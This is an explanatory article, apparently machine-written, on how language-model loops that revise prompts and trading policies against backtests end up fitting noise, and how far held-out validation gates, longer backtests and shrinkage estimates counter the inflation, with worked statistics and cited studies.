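# Overfitting to backtest noise when language models revise prompts and trading policies, and how far held-out validation gates prevent it

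## What does it mean to evolve a prompt or policy against a backtest?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The behavior of an AI system built on one depends on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on the text and code around the model. This text and code includes the instructions in the prompt, documents that describe skills, and rules for using tools. These instructions and decision rules make up the system's *policy*. Changing the weights often takes thousands of trial runs, while anyone can change the policy in a text editor. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to do this editing.

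An automatic editor needs a way to tell whether a new version of a prompt or policy is better than the old one. For systems whose decisions pay off only later, such as trading agents, the usual way is a *backtest*, a simulation of how a policy would have performed on past data. For example, a program replays the market of 2024 one day at a time. It shows the policy only what a trader could have known that morning, simulates its orders and adds up the profit. Evolving a policy against a backtest means repeatedly rewriting the instructions, replaying the past and keeping whichever version did better. Because past prices contain a lot of chance variation, this procedure can easily keep a version that was only lucky.

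### The propose, score and keep loop

Each round starts from the *incumbent*, the version of the policy currently in use. A program records what the incumbent did on past cases and how those cases turned out. A language model reads the record and writes a *revision*, which may change one sentence or the whole text. The program then runs the revision on historical cases and computes its score. A rule called a *gate* accepts or rejects the revision based on that score. The simplest gate is *greedy acceptance*, which keeps any revision that scores higher than the incumbent. An accepted revision becomes the incumbent for the next round. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

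*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, one of the earliest and simplest versions of this loop. At each step, the model received three sample problems and the twenty best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, but no explanation of why one wording beat another. It then wrote eight new instructions. On school-level maths word problems, the search started from "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.5% of the problems used for scoring right. By the sixth step it had reached "Let's do the math!", which got 78.2%.

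Later systems give the revising model much more to read. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed it the system's reasoning, its tool calls and the error messages from failed attempts, and asked it to work out which instruction was at fault. One prompt began as a single line telling a model to turn a question and a summary into a search query, and evolved to fill most of a page. The evolved version includes general advice, such as not merely rephrasing the original question, but also a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks like a leftover from one training question.

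### Two lines of ancestry

Prompt optimisers and program search developed over the same period. In the same month as OPRO, *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) adapted genetic algorithms to prompts. It kept a population of prompts, picked two, and replaced the weaker one with a mutated copy of the stronger. A language model made the mutations, following instructions that it also rewrote during the search. One resulting prompt, little more than the word "SOLUTION", scored 83.9% on the maths problems where OPRO's best instruction had scored 80.2%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) applied the same idea to whole programs, building on the company's work from 2023. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes that system as a generator that varies the better programs and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, that scores them. By 2026 researchers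 had applied both approaches to finance. *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) evolved the code of a Bitcoin trading strategy, and *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had a model rewrite the system prompt of an agent that trades shares.

Finance researchers had known about the underlying problem for decades, though in their case people proposed the rules instead of models. *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1990) showed that a test can mislead badly when researchers use properties of the data to construct it. *The Dangers of Data-Driven Inference* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) tested nearly 9,500 rules based on calendar effects, such as the finding that shares do poorly on Mondays, on 100 years of daily prices. Many rules looked highly significant on their own, but even the best was not significant after accounting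 for the whole search. It also did worse than the benchmark on later data. Investors and academics had carried out this search collectively, trying rules one after another over many years and passing on the ones that seemed to work, a process the paper compares to survival of the fittest. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) named the problem "backtest overfitting" and complained that analysts rarely disclose the *trial count*, the number of distinct versions they scored, including the ones they threw away.

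### An invented agent, through two rounds

Backtests of trading policies usually report a *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Bailey and colleagues give the annualised form as

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

where μ is the mean excess return per period, σ its standard deviation and q the number of periods in a year. A strategy that earns 0.04% a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 0.9%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.71 over 252 trading days.

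Suppose an agent has exactly that record for 2024. (The agent and its numbers are invented, but the design follows the one that Kim and colleagues used.) Each day it looks up prices and news for fifteen large American companies and divides its money between their shares and cash. Its policy reads:

> Check the last 60 days of prices and the latest news for each share. Put more money into shares with rising prices and good news. Never hold more than 20% in one share.

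In the first round, a language model reads the agent's decisions for 2024 alongside the returns. On six of the ten worst days, the agent had just bought a share on good news while its price was falling. The model adds a sentence telling the agent to wait to buy until the price has also risen for five days. The program replays 2024 with the new text, the Sharpe ratio is 0.88, and the program keeps the change under greedy acceptance.

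In the second round the model reads the new record and writes two candidates. One lowers the limit on a single share to 10%. It scores 0.80, and the gate rejects it. The other responds to the fact that four of the largest remaining losses fell on Mondays. It scores 1.12 and becomes the incumbent:

> Check the last 60 days of prices and the latest news for each share. Put more money into shares with rising prices and good news, but do not buy on good news until the price has risen over the past five days. Never hold more than 20% in one share. On Mondays, keep at least half of the money in cash.

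The score has risen by more than half after only four trials, including the original. Both added rules sound sensible. The news rule may well capture something real, and Kim and colleagues mention a very similar rule as an example of what their system might write. The Monday rule is based on four days. If the losses on those days were due to chance, keeping the rule was a *false acceptance*, meaning that the gate kept a revision that does not improve true performance.

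The score could hardly have exposed the mistake, because the program tested the rule on the same four bad Mondays the model had read about before writing it. Bailey and colleagues describe a researcher who does something similar when she tunes a trading system to remove the recommendations she already knows lost money. Kim and colleagues note that a loss can come from poor analysis or an unavoidable shock, and a gain from sound analysis or luck. They therefore show the revising model the agent's reasons as well as its returns. This helps the model find bad arguments, but the reasons for a lucky trade can look just as good as those for a skilful one.

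### Feedback data, gate data and the final holdout

The invented loop used 2024 as both feedback data and gate data. *Feedback data* are the cases whose outcomes the revising model reads when it writes a revision. *Gate data* are the cases used to score revisions and decide whether to keep them, also called the validation, selection or dev set. A careful owner would let the model read 2023, score its revisions on 2024, and reserve 2025 as a *final holdout*, which nobody reads or scores revisions on until the search has ended. The gate data cannot serve as the final holdout because their scores have already influenced the choice of policy.

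An agent's *inflation* is its score on the gate data minus its score on unseen data. If the final version scored 1.12 on the 2024 gate data and 0.60 on the unseen 2025 data, its inflation would be 0.52.

Agrawal and colleagues divide the training data into a feedback set and a selection set. Their algorithm scores a revision on the selection set only after the revision beats its parent on a small batch of feedback cases. The final result comes from a separate test set.

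Many systems are less strict. Yang and colleagues drew their sample problems from the training data and selected instructions by training accuracy, with no validation set by default. They did this "for simplicity", after experiments in which validation scores rose and fell with training scores. Their main results list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of models, so they also used the test set for selection. Kvasiuk and colleagues used prices from 2022 and 2023 only to fit a forecasting model. They used 2024 data to calculate both the performance figures that the language model read and the profit that determined which programs survived, and they held out 2025. The agent that Kim and colleagues built has no gate and immediately uses each rewritten policy for the next batch of trading days.

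Using the same data to show failures to the revising model and to score candidates also makes experiments harder to interpret. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, first drew the failures from the selection set. Enlarging that set changed both the precision of the scores and the information available to the model, so for their main study they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 cases.

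*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) classified 90 works. Of these, 81 had an evaluation that was at least partly held out, but only 54 had one independent of selection. The figure of 54 is rough, because a second, independent coding matched the first on that point in only 67% of cases.

### Exact scores and noisy scores

Using one dataset for everything does little harm when the score is exact. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Anyone can count the multiplications and check the algebra, and the result won't change over time. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models. Running times vary slightly between runs, but an engineer can repeat the measurement until the variation is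 negligible.

Accuracy on a set of questions is less certain. In their search for maths instructions, Yang and colleagues scored each instruction on about 260 problems. If an instruction would solve 75% of all such problems, its measured accuracy on this sample has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

A year of trading profit is a much less reliable score. Under the approximation that Bailey and colleagues use, the one-year Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard deviation of about 1. Roughly one such strategy in six will therefore show a ratio above 1, and the best of ten independent ones will average 1.57. Repeating the backtest does not reduce this uncertainty, because a fixed trading program replayed on the same prices gives the same profit every time. That consistency can make the score look as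 exact as a count of multiplications, but it remains uncertain how well 2024 represents other years.

### Four reasons a good backtest may not repeat

A policy can do well in a backtest and badly afterwards because of chance, but also for three other reasons that need different remedies.

One is *leakage*, where information from after the decision date reaches the system under test. A news search might return an article written a week after that date. The language model's training data may also include how the year turned out. Kim and colleagues apply the same date cutoff to all their retrieval tools and test on months after their models' training data end.

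Another is *regime change*, a lasting shift in how the data behave, so that a once-real relation stops holding. Sullivan and colleagues cite an example from research on the Monday effect. Between 1963 and 1968, American shares tended to fall in every hour of Monday trading. After 1974, the loss came between Friday's close and Monday's opening. A trader who sold at Monday's opening would have avoided the earlier losses but suffered the later ones. Afterwards, it is hard to tell whether such a pattern was real and faded or never existed.

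The simulation may also misrepresent how trading works. A large order moves the price against the buyer, and a backtest that ignores this will favour positions far too big for a real market. Kvasiuk and colleagues add a penalty for this effect, but they still call their set-up "far from being realistic", partly because their price data combine several exchanges and match none of them exactly.

The remaining problem, and the main subject here, is fitted noise. A policy fits noise when it adapts to accidents of the data used to build or choose it, like the four Mondays. Leakage, regime change and a poor simulator can spoil the backtest of a single policy that nobody revised, although a search may also exploit them. Fitted noise comes from revising and choosing policies, so it can appear even when the data are clean, the market is stable and the simulator is perfect.

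## Why does the best-scoring revision look better than it is?

If someone writes a single policy before looking at the data, its score is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of several scores is usually too high, because a version can reach the top by luck as well as by being good. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse, and a web article titled *Optimizer's curse* repeats their simplest example. An analyst compares three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

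### The best of N worthless strategies

The same reasoning works for any number of strategies without skill. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ be the errors in their scores, each normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. For any positive number t,

$$e^{t\,E[\max Z_i]} \le E\left[e^{t\max Z_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\left[e^{tZ_i}\right] = N e^{t^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality: the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The next step holds because the largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and setting t to √(2 ln N), the value that makes the bound tightest, gives

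$$E[\max Z_i] \le \sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For small N this ceiling is well above the true average. Bailey and colleagues use a closer approximation,

$$E[\max Z_i] \approx a+\gamma\,(b-a),\qquad a=\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\right),\quad b=\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{eN-1}{eN}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, e is the base of natural logarithms and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. It works best for large N. For ten strategies it gives the 1.57 in the previous section, while the exact average is 1.54.

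Applying this to trading means multiplying by the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. For a strategy without skill, that error is about 1 after one year and about 1/√y after y years. Recording returns hourly instead of daily would not reduce the error, because the number of returns per year cancels out of the formula when the true ratio is zero.

| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio after one year | Ceiling, √(2 ln N) | Years of data needed to bring the expected best down to 1 |
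|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 10.5 |

Going from 10 trials to 1,000 only about doubles the expected best score, and much of the inflation comes in the first few trials. The best of four worthless strategies averages 1.03 after a year, not far below the 1.12 that the invented agent reached on its fourth trial.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated such searches on pure noise, picking the strategy with the largest score, positive or negative. The chosen strategy passed the usual threshold for statistical significance in about 5% of searches with one candidate, 40% with 10 and 92% with 50. Nikolopoulos then scored the chosen strategies on data not used to choose them. Their absolute scores averaged about 0.8 standard errors regardless of the number of candidates, which is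 the average expected for a single random strategy.

### How long does a backtest need to be?

A longer backtest has less noise. Bailey and colleagues therefore asked how many years of data would hold the expected best of N worthless strategies down to some chosen Sharpe ratio S. They call the answer the minimum backtest length:

$$\text{MinBTL} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max Z_i]}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}$$

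With S set to 1, two years of data allow 7 independent trials and five years allow 45.

Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum backtest length as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. At exactly this length, a search through worthless strategies still produces a winner with a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, so a winner that scores 1 has done no better than luck. Calculating the length also requires knowing the number of trials.

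### When revisions differ in true quality

When some revisions really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang model a round in which a language model writes K revisions. The revisions' true effects have standard deviation s, and the errors in their scores have standard deviation e. Here e covers only noise that differs between revisions. It excludes a lucky score for the incumbent, for example, because that lowers every revision's measured gain equally and doesn't affect which one wins.

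The measured effects therefore have a variance of s² + e². On average, the share of a measured lead that is real is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Animal breeders use the same fraction to predict how much of a prize parent's advantage will show up in its offspring. Write κ for the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The best-scoring revision will appear to lead the average revision by κ√(s² + e²), and the expected overstatement is

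$$(1-h^2)\,\kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

If s is zero, the whole lead is overstatement, as with the worthless strategies.

Suppose a model writes four revisions with a true spread of 2 percentage points, and the gate data measure each with an error of 6 points. For four draws, κ is 1.03 (the ceiling √(2 ln 4) = 1.67 is far too high). The measured scores have a spread of √(2² + 6²) = 6.32 points, so the best revision will appear to be about 1.03 × 6.32 = 6.5 points above the average one. Only a tenth of that lead (4/40), about 0.65 points, is real.

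Whoever runs the loop could try more revisions or use more gate cases. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of gate cases, so using four times as many halves it.

| Revisions | Error e (points) | Apparent lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 6 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

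Scoring 16 revisions on the original gate data takes as much computation as scoring 4 revisions on four times the data. In this example, both choices find a real lead of about 1.1 points, but the winning score overstates that lead by 10.1 points with more revisions and by only 2.6 with more data. The wider search is still useful, but its scores are much less believable. The expected disappointment also shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm from simulations in a correction to their original article.

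Hu and Tang checked the formula on runs in which they had scored every rewrite on 600 extra questions. They used some of these questions as gate data and the rest to estimate each rewrite's true effect. Across nine settings and gate sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction of how much of the winner's lead was real differed from the observed share by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 16 gate questions, the observed share ranged from 1% to 51%. The formula assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, and it overestimated the real share when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

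Under this model, shrinking the winner's score towards the average of all the scores can also correct it. In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) compared several ways of estimating the true Sharpe ratio of the best of 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated strategies. The James–Stein estimator, a form of shrinkage that infers the real share from how widely the scores are spread, performed best overall. Another method subtracts the expected maximum of pure noise from the winner's score, but it subtracted too much when true skill followed a normal distribution. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio, a significance test discussed later, uses a similar noise benchmark.

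Suppose 100 strategies have true Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero, and each gets a one-year backtest. On average, the strategy with the best backtest will show a ratio of about 2.8 but have a true ratio of about 0.56. Subtracting 2.51, the expected best score among 100 strategies with true ratios of zero, overcorrects and leaves only 0.30. Shrinkage instead multiplies the score by the fraction of the variance in backtest scores that comes from true differences between strategies. That fraction is 0.2 here, which gives the correct 0.56. Estimating it requires the scores of rejected versions too, so shrinkage can't be used when a revision loop logs only its winners.

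### Accepting only apparent gains raises the bias

The formula applies to the best-scoring revision whether or not it beats the incumbent, but greedy acceptance also requires it to beat the incumbent. This extra condition makes little difference when most revisions are helpful, but when most are harmful, the ones that pass are mainly those that scored too high by chance.

Hu and Tang give the example of a revision whose true effect is −e. If the standard error e is 6 points, the revision makes the policy 6 points worse. It passes only if the error in its favour is more than 6 points, which happens about 16% of the time. The errors average zero over all such revisions, but they average 1.53e, or about 9.2 points, among the accepted ones. The log therefore shows an average gain of 3.2 points for revisions that make the policy 6 points worse. If the model writes four equally harmful revisions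 per round, with independent errors, at least one will look like an improvement in half of all rounds.

In the runs Hu and Tang used to check the formula, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version. A search can therefore end with a worse version than it started with. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied a similar problem in ordinary machine learning, where programs choose training settings by comparing validation scores. The harm was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried.

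If the loop reuses its gate data, a lucky incumbent can reduce how much later revisions overstate their gains, because they must beat its inflated score without necessarily sharing its luck. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. In their loops with 16 gate questions, revisions that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh gate data predicted 9.7. That fits lock-in, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. The smaller overstatement does not remove the inflation already in the incumbent's score, and that inflated score may block real improvements.

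### Similar revisions lower the bias

Two versions of a trading policy that differ by one sentence will hold mostly the same shares on most days. A lucky year raises both scores, so testing both is less likely to produce a high score by chance than testing two unrelated policies.

Pav suggests that assuming the same correlation, ρ, between every pair of strategies is realistic for many strategy searches. Each score then has a part common to all strategies and an individual part with a variance of 1 − ρ. Only the individual parts determine which worthless strategy scores best, so the expected best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 strategies and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.51 to 1.77, about the same as for 16 independent strategies.

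The four versions of the invented agent scored 0.71, 0.88, 0.80 and 1.12, so the best was 0.24 above their average. If their scores had a correlation of 0.95, chance alone would put the best of four equally good versions about 0.23 above the average. A correlation this high makes the lead expected from chance much smaller, but the differences between the scores are small too. Revisions that share most of their luck may also be nearly equal in quality, in which case the share of the winner's lead that comes from better quality need not rise.

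Nikolopoulos gives a formula for the effective number of trials under correlation,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of strategies, including each strategy with itself. In simulations with 500 worthless strategies, the largest score in either direction averaged 3.26 when the strategies were independent, 1.90 when they formed ten groups of copies, and 0.77 when all of them were identical. Predictions based on the effective number came within 4% of these results.

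The formula suits groups of near-copies, and Nikolopoulos does not claim that it works for every correlation pattern. For the 100 strategies with uniform correlation of 0.5, it gives an effective number of about 4 instead of 16. Rewrites of a single prompt may well resemble this uniform case more than they resemble separate groups of copies. If so, the formula would make a search look safer than it is.

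Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and tried 8,800 monthly trading rules that varied the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The prices had no calendar effect, yet the best rule looked convincing. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and, by a standard test, a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero. If all the rules had been independent, the expected best ratio would have been about 1.9, but many overlapped heavily. For example, buying on the eleventh business day and holding for four days is almost the same as holding for five.

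Similarity between models also protects public benchmarks from overuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By accounting for this similarity, the researchers could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same 50,000 images.

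### A search guided by earlier scores can go either way

The calculations so far assume that each revision's error would average zero if nobody selected a winner. This is true if the model writes every revision before seeing any scores. In a loop, the model writes the fifth revision after seeing how the first four scored on the same data. The new revision probably resembles an earlier one, which reduces the effective number of trials. But it may also build on changes that scored well by luck, so its error can average above zero even before anyone selects a winner.

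Suppose 51 rules guess at random whether a share will rise or fall on each of 250 days. The best of them will be right on about 57% of the days. If we then reverse every rule that was right less than half the time and take a majority vote of all 51, the combined rule is only the 52nd trial. But it will be right on about 64% of the same days, and on only half of later days.

Mania and colleagues give the general rates. When someone fixes k models in advance and scores them on n cases, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). When earlier scores guide the choice of models, a strategy much like the voting rule can raise the error to the order of √(k/n), which grows far faster with k. They also report that replications of popular benchmarks have found much less overfitting than this worst case allows.

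*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) covers both situations with a bound based on information instead of the number of trials. If each score has noise of size σ, selection inflates the chosen score by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

on average, where I is the mutual information between the scores and the final choice. It measures how much the choice depends on the data. A choice among N fixed options can use at most ln N of information, and the bound becomes the familiar √(2 ln N). A language model that can write any text has no fixed list of options, and every score it reads before writing can add to I.

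This matters for Kvasiuk and colleagues' defence of their Bitcoin strategies. In the run they examine most closely, they count 335 trials and compare the best profit with a ceiling for luck based on √(2 ln N). They consider the ceiling conservative because each trial built on earlier ones, and they note that perfectly correlated trials would not raise the expected best. They are right that similarity between trials lowers the expected best, but they do not account for the guidance their language models got from seeing 2024 results before writing each new program.

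The standard deviation used to judge luck is also too small. The best program's 2024 profit was 103 standard deviations above the baseline's, and the ceiling for luck was about 3.4. But that standard deviation was estimated for the baseline strategy, and the best program took much bigger risks. On the 2025 data, it earned about 15 times the baseline's profit with a Sharpe ratio only 1.5 times as high, which implies swings in profit roughly ten times as large. The held-out 2025 profits are better evidence than the comparison with the ceiling.

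## How can written instructions fit noise?

A neural network can fit noise by adjusting millions of numbers until it reproduces random patterns in its training data. A prompt can fit noise without such numbers, because a single sentence can change what an agent does on particular cases, and the revising model chooses its sentences after reading how those cases turned out.

### Inventing a reason for a random loss

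A revising model usually looks for something that the bad cases have in common. Suppose it reads the record of an agent whose trades were all fair coin flips between a gain and a loss. It considers 40 conditions, such as "the trade was on a Monday" or "oil fell the day before", and each condition applies to four trades. It wants a condition under which the agent lost all four times. For any one condition, the chance of this is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. If the conditions are independent, the chance that at least one qualifies by luck is

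$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{40}\approx 0.92$$

On average, 2.5 conditions will have losses on all four trades. With ten trades per condition, the chance that any condition has only losses falls to about 4%.

A language model can supply a plausible reason for almost any condition that qualifies, for example that bad news builds up over the weekend. A rule against trading under such a condition, like the Monday rule, will pass any gate that replays the same trades, but on new data it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

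Models often misdiagnose failures even when those failures have a real cause. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined agents that write a note about each failure before trying again. When the only feedback was pass or fail, 32% to 82% of the diagnoses were plausible but wrong, compared with 17% when software tests showed which input had produced which wrong output. A day's profit or loss is closer to pass-or-fail feedback, and a random loss has no correct diagnosis. Successes may be even harder to learn from. In *STEVE* (2026), a prompt revised using only correct answers ended up worse than the original.

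*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces how a false claim got into a finished prompt. The task was to solve logic puzzles about who is lying, where the right answer for a character is occasionally "unknown". On one puzzle the system answered "unknown" for all three characters. Feedback from a second model, acting as critic, was that all three were telling the truth, which was wrong because one of them really was impossible to determine. The revising model inferred that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the prompt soon included this false claim in capital letters. The claim still raised test accuracy, because the system was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". A higher score on unseen data therefore does not show that the reason behind a rule is true. This rule would lower accuracy if enough of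 the puzzles had no definite answer.

### Narrow rules pile up

Many loops add rules more readily than they remove them. *SAGE* (2026) instructed its revising model to trace every addition to specific errors, write concrete "if X then Y" rules, keep all existing rules and avoid bloat. On one financial labelling task, the model still kept adding rules for telling similar labels apart. The prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and did poorly on the test data, while prompts from two comparison methods levelled off near 3,000 tokens. On another task, though, *SAGE* produced the shortest prompts of the three methods because it had diagnosed a specific fault.

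*Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) offers a simple model in which the first few rules fix common errors, later ones fix rare cases, and beyond some number another rule lowers accuracy. One reason is that rules can conflict, and the number of pairs that might do so grows from 10 with 5 rules to 190 with 20. *STEVE* similarly reports that one round of revision on failed cases helped a lot, but many rounds on hard cases eventually made the prompt worse.

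Rules for rare cases are also the hardest to test with a validation gate. A rule that applies to 1% of cases will affect only two or three of the roughly 260 maths problems that Yang and colleagues used for scoring.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this kind of failure "prompt distributional overfitting". By their definition, it happens when revision lowers the error on the training cases but widens the gap between that error and the error on a different distribution of cases, such as harder versions of the same puzzle. They link it to prompts that become both longer and narrower, and they define a prompt's inefficiency as

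$$I(p)=|p|\times\bigl(1-\bar{s}(p)\bigr)$$

where |p| is its length in tokens and s̄ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. In a counting task, "list each item before counting" applies to every input. "Count tomatoes as vegetables" applies to few.

Nobody can measure s̄ directly, so TextReg has a language model judge it. The model first classifies each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and keeps only the general rules. A running list of earlier rules helps it classify them, because a correction that keeps coming up is more likely to be general. After each rewrite, the system checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the next rewrite comes with instructions to merge, shorten or generalise particular rules. A correction that the task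 needs takes priority over these instructions.

Fu and colleagues revised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects, using four small open models. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, an established method that revises prompts from written criticism. Because TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the revising model, they also tested a version of TextGrad that makes a similar number of calls by generating eight rewrites at each step and keeping the best.

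| Test puzzles | TextGrad | TextGrad with matched calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out an order, 5 objects | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Working out an order, 7 objects | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking swaps, 5 objects | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking swaps, 7 objects | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

TextReg beats ordinary TextGrad by an average of 7.0 points, but its lead is only 2.3 points when TextGrad gets the same number of calls as TextReg, so extra computation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the difference.

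In a separate comparison on two of the models, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens over twelve steps, while accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts grew to only 160 tokens, and accuracy reached 47.0%. Prompt length cannot fully explain these differences, because a third method ended with prompts of 131 tokens, shorter than TextReg's, but scored only 43.9%.

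On new three-object puzzles, however, TextGrad's prompts beat the starting prompt, and beat TextReg's prompts by about two points on average. TextGrad's extra rules worked on unseen puzzles of the same kind but not on harder ones. That is more like a trading policy suited to only one market regime than a policy fitted to chance. TextReg shows that narrow rules can hurt performance, but it gives less evidence about how many of them were noise.

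### Copied cases and answers

A prompt can also contain pieces of the cases, like the question about Madeira in the prompt that GEPA evolved. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested how far a prompt can adapt to cases that the revising model has read. The starting prompt correctly classified 44 of 64 statements as hearsay or not under American law. After revision on other cases, it got 47 right. When the revising model also read the 64 test cases, the new prompt got 61 right. This single small experiment does not show whether the new prompt copied the cases or contained rules written to fit them. But even a short prompt has room for the 64 bits of information in 64 yes-or-no answers.

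In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told the revising model not to reuse any scenario, even with the names changed. They then searched the finished prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark data, a check that would miss paraphrased scenarios. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no matches, and the matches in the other three were only stock phrases.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in an optimiser that revises guidelines for writing prompts, rather than the prompts themselves. Without a constraint, the optimiser found guidelines that led to prompts enforcing the reference answer. A filter for typical answer phrases caught the obvious cases, but missed prompts that revealed the answer by narrowing the possibilities. In a trading policy, an instruction to avoid airline shares in early August could work the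 same way if those shares happened to crash that month in the backtest.

### What accept-or-reject decisions reveal

A revising model that never sees the gate data still learns something about them from which revisions survive. Suppose it writes the Monday rule after reading data from 2023, and the rule passes on 2024 data by luck. In the next round, the model finds the rule in the incumbent, treats it as established and extends it to the day after every public holiday. The new revision then builds on an accident of 2024, even though the model has never seen a price from that year.

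Each decision reveals at most one bit, so ten decisions reveal at most 10 bits, or about 6.9 nats (10 ln 2). By the information bound from the previous section, the average inflation is therefore at most √(2 × 6.9), or about 3.7 standard errors. The usual inflation is probably much smaller.

Many loops reveal more than one bit per round. From the second round on, Mitra and Mahmud showed the revising model every validation question whose result had changed, and usually chose the final prompt by its accuracy on those same validation questions. Kvasiuk and colleagues also ran a 200-round search with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which every request included a tree of all earlier ideas and their scores on 2024 data.

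### Why text might resist overfitting

Some experiments suggest that prompts are bad at memorising noise. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) randomly changed some of the training labels, then searched for the words that best helped a model classify images. As they changed more labels, accuracy fell on both the training and test images. The prompts, which had five tokens for each category, could not fit the false labels.

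Melcer and colleagues found something similar with a language model. They ran a prompt optimiser ten times through the same 30 questions, and accuracy on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. When they supplied consistently wrong answers, the optimised prompts did not fit them. Wrong answers did not significantly lower test accuracy either, although the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Their explanation is that optimisers mostly improve the answer format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely use insights from a particular question. Their optimiser used only three questions at a time, which may also have made memorising harder.

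A mathematical argument points the same way. Before seeing any task data, a language model assigns a probability to every possible prompt, with short and natural ones getting the most. Probabilities add up to 1, so only a few prompts can have a high one. A search that ends on such a prompt has therefore had few chances to get lucky. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, start from a standard bound, which for a single chosen prompt p becomes

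$$R(p)\le \hat{R}(p)+\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here R̂ is the error rate on the m cases used for the search, R is the true error rate, P(p) is the prompt's probability and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The term −ln P(p) measures how surprising the prompt is. If a search chooses among N equally likely prompts, this term equals ln N, and the expected score of the best of N worthless strategies also depended on ln N.

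An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. The surprise must be well below 2m to avoid this. With m = 160 cases and δ at 10%, a surprise of 17 allows the true error to be up to 28 percentage points above the measured error. A 350-token prompt might have a surprise of 700, assuming 2 per token, which would allow a gap of more than 100 points.

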